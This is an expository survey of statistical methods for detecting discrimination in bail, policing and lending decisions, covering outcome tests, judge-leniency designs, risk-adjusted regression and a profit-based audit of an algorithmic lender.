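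Arnold and colleagues argue that inaccurate stereotypes are a better explanation than dislike. Black judges showed bias against Black defendants, which fits poorly with most theories of racial animus. The bias was also larger among part-time and inexperienced judges, who may rely more on quick impressions. In Philadelphia full-time specialists set bail, whereas the Miami judges in the study were trial judges who covered weekend shifts once or twice a year. The study found no bias against Hispanic defendants, who, unlike Black defendants, were not noticeably over-represented among those with the highest predicted risk. Arnold and colleagues count mistaken beliefs as bias, while Canay and colleagues dispute when a gap at the margin reveals bias.

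Random assignment can also help estimate a base rate, which limits the possible thresholds. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those whom judges detained. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment, and the rest to bias from omitting differences in risk. According to Feigenberg and Miller, this approach doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order.

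### Loan examiners at a British lender

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applies the design to a company in the United Kingdom that makes high-cost loans. Each branch assigns first-time applicants by blind rotation to loan examiners of the same nationality. Examiners decide only whether to approve a loan and can't change its size, interest rate or repayment schedule, which supports the assumption that they affect the outcome only through the approval decision.

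The main outcome was the lender's long-run profit from a customer, so the threshold here is an expected profit rather than a chance of repayment. Marginal immigrant applicants earned the company £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones. The gap between women and men was not statistically detectable. These results indicate that examiners held immigrant and older applicants to a higher standard. Ordinary comparisons of average outcomes showed much smaller differences.

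The gap between immigrant and native-born applicants is harder to interpret than the gap by age. Because the rotation matches applicants with examiners of the same nationality, the two groups may largely meet different examiners. Stricter standards among the examiners who handle immigrants could then produce the gap even if each examiner applied the same standard to both groups.

The apparent bias vanished when Dobbie and colleagues replaced long-run profit with short-run default, the measure by which the company judged its examiners. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to miss early payments than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit. Examiners who tried to avoid early defaults would therefore reject immigrant and older applicants who would have been profitable in the long run. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the examiners applied equal standards for short-run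 default and that the company's incentives caused the bias. They estimate that replacing examiners with a machine-learning prediction of long-run profit would raise earnings by about 61 percent per marginal applicant and about 21 percent per applicant overall.

### Why traffic stops rarely fit

The design suits courts and lenders that assign cases by rota. It suits policing less well because patrol officers choose which drivers to stop. One officer may stop people for broken tail lights and another only for dangerous driving, so the drivers they stop can differ in risk even on the same road. Officers also work different areas and shifts. If an officer who searches often works where more drivers carry contraband, the extra searches may succeed because the drivers are different, and the calculation would give the wrong success rate for borderline searches.

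Searches are also rare. Florida's troopers averaged about six searches each over nearly two years, too few to measure one officer's leniency reliably, let alone separately for each race. Officers may differ in skill as well as strictness. A trooper who is good at spotting smugglers and one who searches young men with old cars won't rank drivers in the same order, so monotonicity fails.

Feigenberg and Miller found a rare setting that meets the first of these requirements. They studied drivers whom Texas troopers stopped for speeding, and compared troopers who made stops on the same stretch of highway at the same time of the week. Shift schedules and the troopers' locations then mostly determine which trooper a speeding driver meets. Troopers searched about 1 percent of these drivers, but the rate ranged from zero for the trooper at the 10th percentile to 3 percent for the trooper at the 90th.

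Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. The extra searches were therefore about as successful as the others, so the average hit rate was close to the marginal hit rate. Feigenberg and Miller got similar results when they followed the same drivers through several stops, and when they compared stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas.

The average and marginal hit rates were equal, as Knowles and colleagues predicted, but apparently for a different reason. Drivers showed little sign of responding to searches. Instead, troopers seemed unable to tell which of the drivers they considered searching were more likely to carry contraband.

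Extra searches found contraband at similar rates for Black and white drivers and at a lower rate for Hispanic drivers. If all troopers ranked drivers the same way, this pattern would indicate bias against Hispanic drivers but not Black drivers. Feigenberg and Miller reject that inference because troopers in Texas ranked drivers differently. At the same place and time, troopers searched Black drivers about 160 percent more often than white drivers. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that troopers could have searched all groups at the same rate, made as many searches in total and found more contraband.

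## Estimating risk from individual records

Comparing decision makers works only if several of them face similar people, which seldom happens in policing. An analyst with detailed records can instead estimate each person's success probability, then check whether officers or lenders act at the same rate on people from different groups who have the same estimate. Jung and colleagues call this method risk-adjusted regression. It is a benchmark test because it compares decision rates, but it adjusts only for estimated risk instead of a list of recorded facts.

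### Adjusting for too much

Analysts who run benchmark tests usually worry about omitted-variable bias and try to prevent it by adjusting for every fact in the records. This can cause the opposite error, which Ayres named included-variable bias. It arises when the analyst adjusts for something that influenced the decision but doesn't justify it.

Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which Black employees were much less likely to have. The US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little relation to job performance and ruled the requirement illegal regardless of the company's motive.

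A simplified version of a model in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* shows how a regression could have hidden the problem. Suppose 70 of 100 white employees and 30 of 100 Black employees have a diploma. The company promotes half of the diploma holders of each race and nobody else. It therefore promotes 35 white and 15 Black employees, but the gap vanishes when an analyst compares only people with the same education. If employees without a diploma would do the job equally well, this adjustment has removed the disparity the analyst was looking for.

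Adjusting for a qualification is right if the qualification matters for the job. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a company that requires a computer science degree for software engineering jobs. An analyst who left the degree out would introduce omitted-variable bias and could mistake a reasonable requirement for discrimination.

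Many facts are harder to classify. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, an applicant's zip code is partly a stand-in for race, but it may also help predict repayment. Ayres suggested including such facts but capping their influence at a justifiable level. That level is hard to determine. Risk-adjusted regression in effect sets it from the data, by counting each fact only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

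### Risk-adjusted regression

The method has three steps:

1. The analyst takes the people whom officers searched, or whose loans the bank approved, and fits a model that predicts success from everything in their records. The model then gives an estimated risk $\hat R$ to everyone, including the people whom officers let go or the bank rejected.
2. The analyst compares the groups' decision rates, adjusting only for $\hat R$.
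3. The analyst calculates how far the result could change if the records lack something that the decision maker knew.

The comparison in step 2 uses the regression

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=g, \hat R) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_g + c(\hat R)\big)$$

where $c$ is a curve that describes how the decision rate changes with estimated risk. The term $\theta_g$ is zero for white people. For any other group, $\exp(\theta_g)$ is the group's odds of a search or a loan divided by the odds for white people with the same estimated risk. The comparison is between people at the same level of risk, so if the risk estimates are right, it avoids the infra-marginality problem.

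Jung and colleagues include race and gender in their risk model. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignored gender would overstate women's risk. But Grossman and colleagues point out that including race can mask statistical discrimination, which outcome tests also miss.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. They studied the decision to frisk, which has a clear purpose and a recorded result. The records include the officer's reasons for each stop, such as a suspicious bulge or "furtive movements". Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on people frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011.

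Officers frisked 44 percent of the white, 57 percent of the Black and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians they stopped. The next table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white pedestrians.

| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded facts (ordinary regression) | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
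| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Odds twice as high would mean that where officers frisk 44 percent of white pedestrians, they frisk 61 percent of equally risky Black pedestrians.

The ordinary regression understates the disparity because it controls for every recorded reason, including poor predictors of risk. Officers' reports of furtive movements, for example, are correlated with race but only weakly related to whether someone has a weapon. The risk-adjusted disparity is even larger than the raw one because the stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. The model's estimates of the share carrying weapons were 2.7 percent for white, 1.5 percent for Black and 1.7 percent for Hispanic pedestrians.

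A risk-adjusted disparity doesn't always mean that officers applied a double standard by race. Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded facts but not on race. Compared with equally risky white pedestrians, Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic pedestrians 1.7 times, because the simulated decisions depended on facts that were related to race but only loosely to risk. The ordinary regression found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression recovered the true figures. The method measures disparities that risk doesn't justify, whether they come from a lower threshold for one group or from judging everyone's risk poorly.

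The New York frisks don't look like they followed a strict risk threshold, since officers frisked even the people with the lowest estimated risk more than 40 percent of the time. They may have known things that the forms omit, or paid little attention to the chance of finding a weapon. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low risk levels and less often at high ones, so any single figure for that disparity depends on how the analyst averages over risk levels.

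### People whose outcomes nobody observed

The main difficulty is that the records show outcomes only for people officers searched or people who received loans. Applying the risk model to everyone else assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, those officers searched were no more likely to be armed than those they didn't search. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. It fails if officers act on something they don't record.

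Suppose that two groups of pedestrians have identical records. Officers frisk only people who give suspicious answers, and 10 percent of those people are armed, compared with 1 percent of the others. In group A, 20 percent give suspicious answers, and in group B, 40 percent do. Frisks find weapons 10 percent of the time in both groups, so a model fitted to the records of people who were frisked assigns everyone a risk of 10 percent. The analyst then sees that officers frisked 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B at the same estimated risk, and reports a large disparity, although officers applied one rule to everyone. The risk estimates cause omitted-variable bias here because the records don't include the suspicious answers.

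A calibration check wouldn't reveal the error. Jung and colleagues found that their predictions agreed well with the observed frequencies within each racial group, but those frequencies come only from people whom officers frisked, and in the example the predictions for those people are exactly right.

To test how much such gaps could matter, Jung and colleagues assumed that one yes-or-no fact about each pedestrian went unrecorded. They allowed it to raise the odds of a frisk and the odds of carrying a weapon by any factor up to three, and to be common in one race and rare in another. Under every combination, officers were still more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than equally risky white pedestrians. They chose the limit of three by testing it on their artificial data, where they knew the true disparities. When they hid 20 of the recorded reasons for each stop, the resulting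 range contained the true disparities.

This is good evidence against a moderate gap in the records. It doesn't rule out a decisive one, such as the suspicious answers in the example, which determined whether officers frisked someone and raised the odds of a weapon elevenfold. Officers' unrecorded observations may also differ from the reasons on the form, many of which had little relation to risk.

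In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a revision of the study, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarize the possible error as the average difference between a person's true and estimated risk. For a given average error, the new method finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with the recorded hit rates. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* applies the method to three sets of precincts, grouped by the racial mix of the people police stopped. The estimated disparities were similar in all three, but where at least 97 percent of stops involved non-white people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could have reversed the result. That error is large relative to the average risk of 1.7 percent, though Jung and colleagues produced one of that size in a simulation where the records lacked a great deal of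 relevant information.

### Searches in California

Grossman and colleagues applied risk-adjusted regression to about 1.5 million stops that 50 large California agencies made in 2022. They counted only searches that appeared to be discretionary, excluding those made solely because of an arrest, a warrant or a parole condition. Officers made such searches in 20 percent of stops of Black people, 15 percent of stops of Hispanic people and 9 percent of stops of white people. They found contraband in 32, 29 and 34 percent of those searches, respectively.

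For each agency, Grossman and colleagues estimated every stopped person's chance of carrying contraband. In most of the ten largest agencies, officers were substantially more likely to search Black and Hispanic people than white people with the same estimated risk. For several agencies, this conclusion would hold even if the analysis had left out a factor as important as the offence that prompted the stop.

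They also looked for better ways to choose whom to search, including a simple rule in which an officer adds two small whole numbers and compares the total with a cutoff for that city and offence. They estimated that in most of the ten agencies, officers using such a rule could find at least as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps in searches per resident. If so, the existing gaps in those agencies weren't necessary to find that much contraband.

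Both findings depend on estimates of risk for people whom officers did not search, and the California records are a weak basis for those estimates. The model's inputs include the officer's stated grounds for a search, such as contraband in plain view, and officers record these only when they search someone. Gaebler and Goel used the robust outcome test on California's records partly because of this gap. Grossman and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, not as proof that any agency broke the law.

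The method needs decisions whose success can be measured, and enough positive decisions to train a model. It suits bail and lending better than college admissions, where people disagree about what makes a decision successful.

### False positive rates under a common threshold

Critics often judge an algorithm by its false positive rate, the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. In police searches, this is the false alarm rate that Meyer and Gonzalez calculated for Durham. In the threshold model it equals

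$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=g) = \frac{\int_{t_g}^{1} (1-r)\,f_g(r)\,dr}{\int_{0}^{1} (1-r)\,f_g(r)\,dr}$$

Like a success rate, a false positive rate averages over people far from the threshold. It also depends on people below the threshold, because its denominator includes the true negatives. Two groups with different risk distributions will therefore usually have different false positive rates under the same threshold.

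Grossman and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 defendants awaiting trial. Low-risk defendants have a 10 percent chance of violating the terms of their release and high-risk defendants a 40 percent chance. A judge who can perfectly distinguish high-risk from low-risk defendants detains everyone at high risk and releases everyone else.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, all released | 70 | 60 |
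| High-risk defendants, all detained | 30 | 40 |
| Defendants who would not violate | 81 | 78 |
| Detained defendants who would not violate | 18 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 22 percent | 31 percent |

The judge treats defendants with the same risk identically, yet harmless defendants in group 2 are more likely to go to jail. The false negative rate, the share of eventual violators whom the judge releases, is 37 percent in group 1 and 27 percent in group 2. An algorithm that estimated risk perfectly would produce the same gaps if a court applied one cutoff to its scores.

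To equalise the false positive rates, the judge would have to detain about 8 low-risk defendants from group 1 or release about 11 high-risk defendants from group 2. Either way, the judge would treat people with the same risk differently. Grossman and colleagues draw on Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023), who extend the argument to a wider range of error rates.

The example is also an objection to the way Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measured discrimination among New York judges. They compared release rates for white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, and averaged the gaps for violators and non-violators. Applied to the hypothetical judge, their measure attributes almost 9 points of the 10-point gap in release rates to unequal treatment. Their measure differs from risk-adjusted regression because it matches defendants by what they would actually do, which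 no judge can know in advance, rather than by the risk that a judge could have estimated.

Hellman (2020) defends a more modest use of error rates, as a sign of possible unfairness that justifies further investigation. Grossman and colleagues reply that a gap in decision rates can already justify an investigation, and that judges and lawyers can more easily see why such a gap might be innocent.

The choice between these measures matters more when the groups' risk distributions differ more. Grossman and colleagues found that, across California agencies, the measure from Arnold and colleagues broadly agreed with risk-adjusted regression, probably because the racial groups had similar estimated risk distributions in most places. In Fairfield, where the distributions differed markedly, only risk-adjusted regression indicated an unjustified disparity in searches of Hispanic people.

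## Default rates and loan profits as evidence of lending discrimination

Loan records show both whether the borrower repaid and how much the lender earned. In a 1990s dispute over mortgages, economists used default rates in place of profit. More recent studies measure profit directly.

### The Boston study and its critics

*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, was an unusually detailed benchmark test. It added data on applicants and properties to public mortgage records, which showed that lenders denied minority applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Minority applicants had heavier debts, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the value of the home. These differences explained much of the gap, but about 8 percentage points remained, according to Bhutta and colleagues.

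Critics suspected that the study had left out information the lenders had. Tootell, who worked on the study, reports that some observers treated any remaining racial gap as proof of a missing variable. Becker responded with the outcome test, arguing that if banks were discriminating, their minority borrowers should default less often than their white ones.

Default rates can stand in for profit if every borrower pays the same interest rate. Tootell built a model on that assumption to give default studies their best chance. A lender earns the mortgage rate $r_M$ if the borrower repays, loses a share $\ell$ of the loan if the borrower defaults, and could earn $r_s$ on a safe investment. Lending pays when the chance of default $P$ is below

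$$P^* = \frac{r_M - r_s}{r_M + \ell}$$

With a mortgage rate of 8 percent, a safe rate of 6 percent and a 30 percent loss on default, an unprejudiced lender's cutoff is a 5.3 percent chance of default. A prejudiced lender would apply a lower cutoff to minority applicants. But even in this model, the average default rate includes all borrowers below the cutoff, not only those near it, so the infra-marginality problem remains.

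### Defaults on federally insured mortgages

In *Race, redlining, and residential mortgage loan performance* (1994), Berkovec, Canner and colleagues tried to get round the infra-marginality problem by comparing borrowers with similar records. They studied mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency, insures against default. Becker's theory predicts that if lenders are prejudiced, default rates will be lower among minority borrowers and in minority neighbourhoods, but the study found that they were not.

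In the model in their 1996 article, a lender judges creditworthiness from facts that the analyst also has, such as income, and from others that only the lender sees. Lenders give the best applicants conventional loans, give the middle group FHA loans and reject the rest. If a prejudiced lender sets both cutoffs higher for minority applicants, some who would have received conventional loans get FHA loans instead, and the weakest of those who would have received FHA loans are rejected. Minority FHA borrowers should then be more creditworthy, on the facts only the lender sees, than white FHA borrowers with the same recorded facts, and so default less often.

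Berkovec and colleagues tested this on nearly 220,000 loans from 1987 to 1989, which they followed until early 1993. Among the 1987 loans, 9.0 percent of Black borrowers and 4.3 percent of white borrowers defaulted. After adjusting for borrower, loan and neighbourhood characteristics, Black borrowers still defaulted about 2 percentage points more often. Lenders' losses after a default also tended to be higher on loans to Black borrowers. Berkovec and colleagues concluded that these findings were evidence against substantial bias in mortgage lending.

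The records lacked credit histories, which the Boston study had found important. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission inflated the coefficient for Black borrowers by as much as 40 percent, too little to change its sign. But the sign alone can't show whether lenders discriminated, because the measured gap in defaults combines any reduction caused by a stricter lending standard with any increase caused by risks missing from the data.

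Suppose white and minority applicants have identical files. Half of the white applicants have a 3 percent chance of default and half have a 9 percent chance. Half of the minority applicants have a 7 percent chance and half have a 9 percent chance. A lender accepts white applicants with up to a 10 percent chance of default and minority applicants with up to an 8 percent chance. Its white borrowers default 6 percent of the time and its minority borrowers 7 percent, so comparing default rates would suggest no discrimination against minority applicants, even though the lender holds them to a stricter standard.

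### Why the analyst needs to miss something, but not too much

Galster objected that the method works only if the analyst lacks some of the lender's information. If the records contained everything the lender knew, borrowers with the same records would default at the same rate whatever cutoffs the lender used, so the race coefficient would be zero with or without discrimination. If the records contained none of it, the analyst could only compare raw averages. If they contained some of it, a gap in default rates could come from a stricter standard or from other differences in the missing information, and the analyst couldn't separate the two.

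Tootell argued that the missing evidence concerns the rejected applicants. If a lender requires a score of 60 from white applicants and 65 from minority applicants, it discriminates against minority applicants who score between 60 and 65. They get no loans, so a study of defaults omits them and has no minority borrowers to compare with white borrowers in that range. A lender could also refuse good loans in minority neighbourhoods, apply one standard everywhere else, and still have equal default rates.

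Gaebler and Goel list Carr and Megbolugbe (1993) alongside Galster among the economists who pointed out the outcome test's limitations. In Ferguson and Peters's model, equal default rates are a sign of discrimination against minority applicants, and equal denial rates are a sign of discrimination against majority applicants. The R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* nevertheless revived Becker's argument after 2017, holding that there is no problem if a group's default rate is the same as or higher than that of other groups.

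Minority applicants tend to have riskier recorded characteristics, so Berkovec and colleagues thought their unrecorded ones were probably riskier too. If so, the missing information makes a study of loan denials likely to exaggerate discrimination and a study of defaults likely to miss it. Yinger (1996), in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, suggested that a cynic might attribute the popularity of default studies to this bias.

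In the same exchange, Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, concluded that the higher default rates of Black households were no evidence at all about discriminatory treatment. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, sided with the critics but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had already acknowledged the critics' points. In their reply, Berkovec and colleagues agreed that the results "do not prove that discrimination does not exist" but maintained that studies of loan performance add something to the debate. This position is weaker than their article's conclusion and better supported by the evidence.

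*Discrimination, Competition, and Loan Performance in FHA Mortgage Lending* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1998) uses a design that depends less on complete records. Prejudice costs lenders money, so they should indulge it more where they face little competition. Statistical discrimination is profitable, so it shouldn't follow that pattern. For example, if missing credit histories add 2 percentage points to the racial gap in defaults everywhere, and prejudice subtracts 1 point in markets with few lenders, the gap should be 2 points in competitive markets and 1 point in concentrated ones.

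The study found no statistically significant evidence of prejudice. Its test is better than the earlier ones because a constant difference in unseen risk cancels out. But it can detect only prejudice that varies with competition, and it assumes that the unseen differences between borrowers don't also vary with competition.

For mortgages, defaults are also a poor measure of profit. Bhutta and colleagues point out that government guarantees cover much of the loss from default, and that borrowers of different races pay off their loans early at different rates. A borrower who refinances doesn't default on the original loan but stops paying interest to the lender. The same problem arose at the British consumer lender described earlier, where examiners' standards looked equal when judged by short-run default but unequal when judged by long-run profit.

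### How pricing for risk changes the test

Many lenders now charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates instead of offering everyone the same rate. Interest rates, like bail amounts, can be adjusted by degrees, so a lender can set each borrower's rate to yield the same expected return. No borrower is then far above the margin, and the average return in a group equals the return on its marginal loans.

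Suppose that a lender makes one-year loans and loses everything if a borrower defaults. If $p$ is the chance of default and $i$ is the interest rate, the expected return is

$$(1-p)(1+i) - 1$$

To earn 8 percent, the lender has to charge 12.5 percent to a borrower with a 4 percent chance of default and 20 percent to a borrower with a 10 percent chance. Two groups of 100 borrowers differ only in how many of each kind they contain:

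| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a 4 percent chance of default | 80 | 20 |
| Borrowers with a 10 percent chance of default | 20 | 80 |
| Default rate | 5.2 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Average interest rate | 14.0 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Average return | 8 percent | 8 percent |

The equal returns correctly indicate that the lender is neither more lenient with group B nor overcharging it, although a comparison of default rates suggests leniency and a comparison of interest rates suggests overcharging. If the lender charged the riskier members of group B 25 percent instead of 20, its return on them would be 12.5 percent, and the group's average return would rise to 11.6 percent.

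The example assumes that the lender cares only about the average return. Many lenders want a higher return on riskier loans to compensate for the uncertainty. Suppose the lender aims for 7 percent on safer borrowers and 10 percent on riskier ones in both groups. Its average return is then 7.6 percent on group A and 9.4 percent on group B. The gap of 1.8 points looks like overcharging of group B, although borrowers with the same risk pay the same rate. The infra-marginality problem arises again because the average return depends on how risk is distributed within each group.

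This can hide mispricing as well as make it appear where there is none. If the lender undercharged group B so that its return on their loans fell to 7.6 percent, it would appear to treat the two groups equally. An analyst therefore needs to compare the return on each group's loans with the return the lender sought from borrowers of that risk.

### An audit of an online lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied the profit test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US lending platform made in 2019. The platform approves and prices loans without human involvement. Unlike most outside researchers, they had every variable the platform used to estimate risk.

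They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly as much as the money lent. For a loan of $P$ with monthly payments $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_M$, it is the monthly rate $r$ that solves

$$P = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{c_m}{(1+r)^m}$$

converted to an annual rate. This measure captures when borrowers stop paying. A default in the third month costs the lender much more than a default in the thirtieth, but a default rate counts both equally.

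Coots and colleagues pooled the payments of each group and found these returns:

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7 percent | 19.4 percent | 8.3 to 8.8 percent |
| Hispanic | 12.4 percent | 20.3 percent | 8.3 to 8.8 percent |
| Asian | 10.6 percent | 19.1 percent | 8.3 to 8.8 percent |
| Black | 13.4 percent | 20.2 percent | 7.7 percent |
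| Women | 10.5 percent | 19.6 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Men | 11.8 percent | 19.7 percent | 8.3 percent |

The returns suggest that the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable prices. Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers but also paid higher interest rates, and the platform earned about as much from them as from white borrowers. An analyst using only default rates would take the higher defaults as a sign of leniency toward Hispanic borrowers.

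Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same average interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid about the same average rate.

### Three other explanations

The platform does seek higher returns on riskier loans, so Coots and colleagues checked whether its targets could explain the gaps. The platform sets its target according to the cumulative loss rate, the share of a loan that it expects never to collect:

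$$\frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t)$$

Here $P_0$ is the original loan, $f(t)$ is the chance of default in month $t$, $P_t$ is the amount still owed then and $R_t$ is what the lender expects to recover. Attitudes to risk can't explain the lower returns from Black borrowers and men. The platform would have accepted lower returns from these groups if it had expected them to be safer than others, but its targets for both were among the highest, and it went on to lose a larger share of the money it lent them. Attitudes to risk should therefore have produced higher returns from both groups.

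Coots and colleagues next asked whether the platform misjudged risk. It wouldn't release its own risk scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or gender. They checked its calibration by comparing predicted and actual default rates within each group. The model was accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women.

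Because the substitute might differ from the platform's own model, Coots and colleagues also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, which should mean the platform considered them about equally risky. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. This supports the view that the platform's own scores contain the same errors. Regulators could repeat this check without access to a lender's model.

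The remaining possibility was that men and Black applicants shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues used the 2019 loans to model returns from estimated risk, loan size and interest rate. They then predicted returns for people the platform approved between 2021 and 2023, assuming everyone had accepted the first loan they asked for. Black borrowers and men still had lower predicted returns.

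This last check is the weakest, because only 14.7 percent of approved applicants in the later data accepted an offer, so the prediction for the many who declined has to be based on the experience of those who accepted. Interest rates were also higher in the later period. The acceptance rates fit the shopping explanation for men, who accepted less often than women (13.8 against 15.4 percent), but not for Black applicants, who accepted more often than white applicants (16.4 against 13.4 percent).

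The audit can't fully separate a pricing error from bad luck. The loans ran from 2019 into 2022, so the pandemic affected repayments, and the platform couldn't have foreseen this when it set the rates. If the effects differed between groups, even a lender with good forecasts would have earned unequal returns. Data from other years would help show whether the gaps persist.

### When a race-blind model applies unequal thresholds

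A miscalibrated model can create an unintended double standard. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated risk of default is at most 10 percent. If the model underestimates the risk of borderline Black applicants by 2 points, the lender in effect accepts them with a true risk of up to 12 percent. If it overestimates the risk of borderline women by 1 point, they need a true risk of 9 percent or less. In the threshold model, the single cutoff on the estimated chance of repayment becomes three thresholds on the true chance: 90 percent for correctly judged applicants, 88 percent for Black applicants and 91 percent for women.

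Coots and colleagues then added race and gender to the model. The new model was well calibrated for every group but barely better at ranking borrowers. The chance that a randomly chosen defaulter was rated riskier than a randomly chosen repayer rose only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent. Overall accuracy can therefore barely change even when the calibration errors for particular groups disappear.

Coots and colleagues predicted that the change would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by about 1 point for other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for everyone else.

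Fair-lending law forbids the platform from using such a model. Lenders could instead look for other facts that explain the remaining differences in risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that one might be whether a borrower can get help from family and friends in a financial emergency, but they don't know what causes the errors. A lender may also have no practical way to measure such things.

### Refused applicants and guessed identities

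A profit test uses only loans that a lender made, so it can't detect unjustified refusals. Suppose a lender rejects half of its minority applicants by lottery and prices loans correctly for the rest. The lottery doesn't change the distribution of risk among minority borrowers, and returns match across groups. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing. A benchmark test of approvals would reveal the lottery if the analyst had good measures of risk.

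Discrimination in loan approvals can be harder to detect than discrimination in pricing. If a lender rejected every minority applicant with more than a 5 percent chance of default but charged the remaining minority borrowers fair prices, returns would again match across groups. The profit test avoids the infra-marginality problem when comparing prices, but it doesn't identify the lender's approval threshold.

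The test also depends on knowing each borrower's group. US law generally bars lenders from collecting race and gender on loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated both. For race, it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. It estimated gender from first names. A borrower with a 60 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.6 of a person in the Black group.

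Such guesses about race tend to blur differences between groups. Suppose that the true return is 7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and 8.5 percent on loans to white borrowers. If 30 percent of the borrowers guessed to be Black are white, and 5 percent of those guessed to be white are Black, the measured returns are about 7.5 and 8.4 percent, and the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to about 1. Coots and colleagues cite research which found that guessing race can substantially understate racial disparities, so the true gaps may be larger.

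Errors in guessing borrowers' race may not be random. If Black borrowers in mostly white neighbourhoods repay more often than other Black borrowers, and the method tends to classify them as white, it will exaggerate the gap in default rates. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis by assigning each person to the most likely group. That checks how they used the probabilities, but it relies on the same names and addresses.

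### Evidence from credit scores and mortgage approvals

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) link credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. They study VantageScore 4.0, a common US credit score whose formula can't use race, income, location or age. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some obligation in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people. The score therefore underestimates differences in risk between these groups, as the platform's model appeared to do.

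The company behind the score had earlier reported no racial bias, using zip codes as a proxy for race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding and showed that it was mainly due to the zip codes. Zip codes are a less accurate proxy than names and addresses together, but the reversal is still a strong reason for caution about audits that rely on guesses about race.

These figures cover every debt in a person's credit file, including unpaid phone and utility bills, which are the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults. A lender that used a credit score cutoff of 650 would apply different thresholds to different groups for the risk of falling behind on any bill, but not necessarily for the risk of default on its own loan. Bakker and colleagues note that a study by Blattner and Nelson found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants.

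The direction of the bias also depends on how bias is defined. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had lower scores than white people with the same later record of delinquency. One could conclude from this that the score disadvantages Black people who will pay their bills. But as with the false positive rates in the previous section, such gaps can arise from differences in the risk distributions even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

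A score can also misjudge individuals within a group. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and raised their standing overall. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the lending audit, in which a better-calibrated model would approve fewer Black applicants, because a score can misjudge individuals and also be miscalibrated for their group as a whole.

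Suppose a score gives each of 100 people in a group a 15 percent chance of default, but half of them actually have a 10 percent chance and half have a 30 percent chance. The score underestimates the group's average risk, which is 20 percent, but overestimates the risk of the safer half. Adding group identity to the model would raise the estimate for everyone in the group to 20 percent, which would overestimate the safer half's risk by even more. Better information about individuals would lower the safer half's estimate to 10 percent.

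Bhutta and colleagues instead studied whether mortgage lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Recorded risk factors explained all but about 2 percentage points of that gap, and this unexplained portion was a quarter of the size found in the Boston study. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline to better compliance with the law, not to differences in method.

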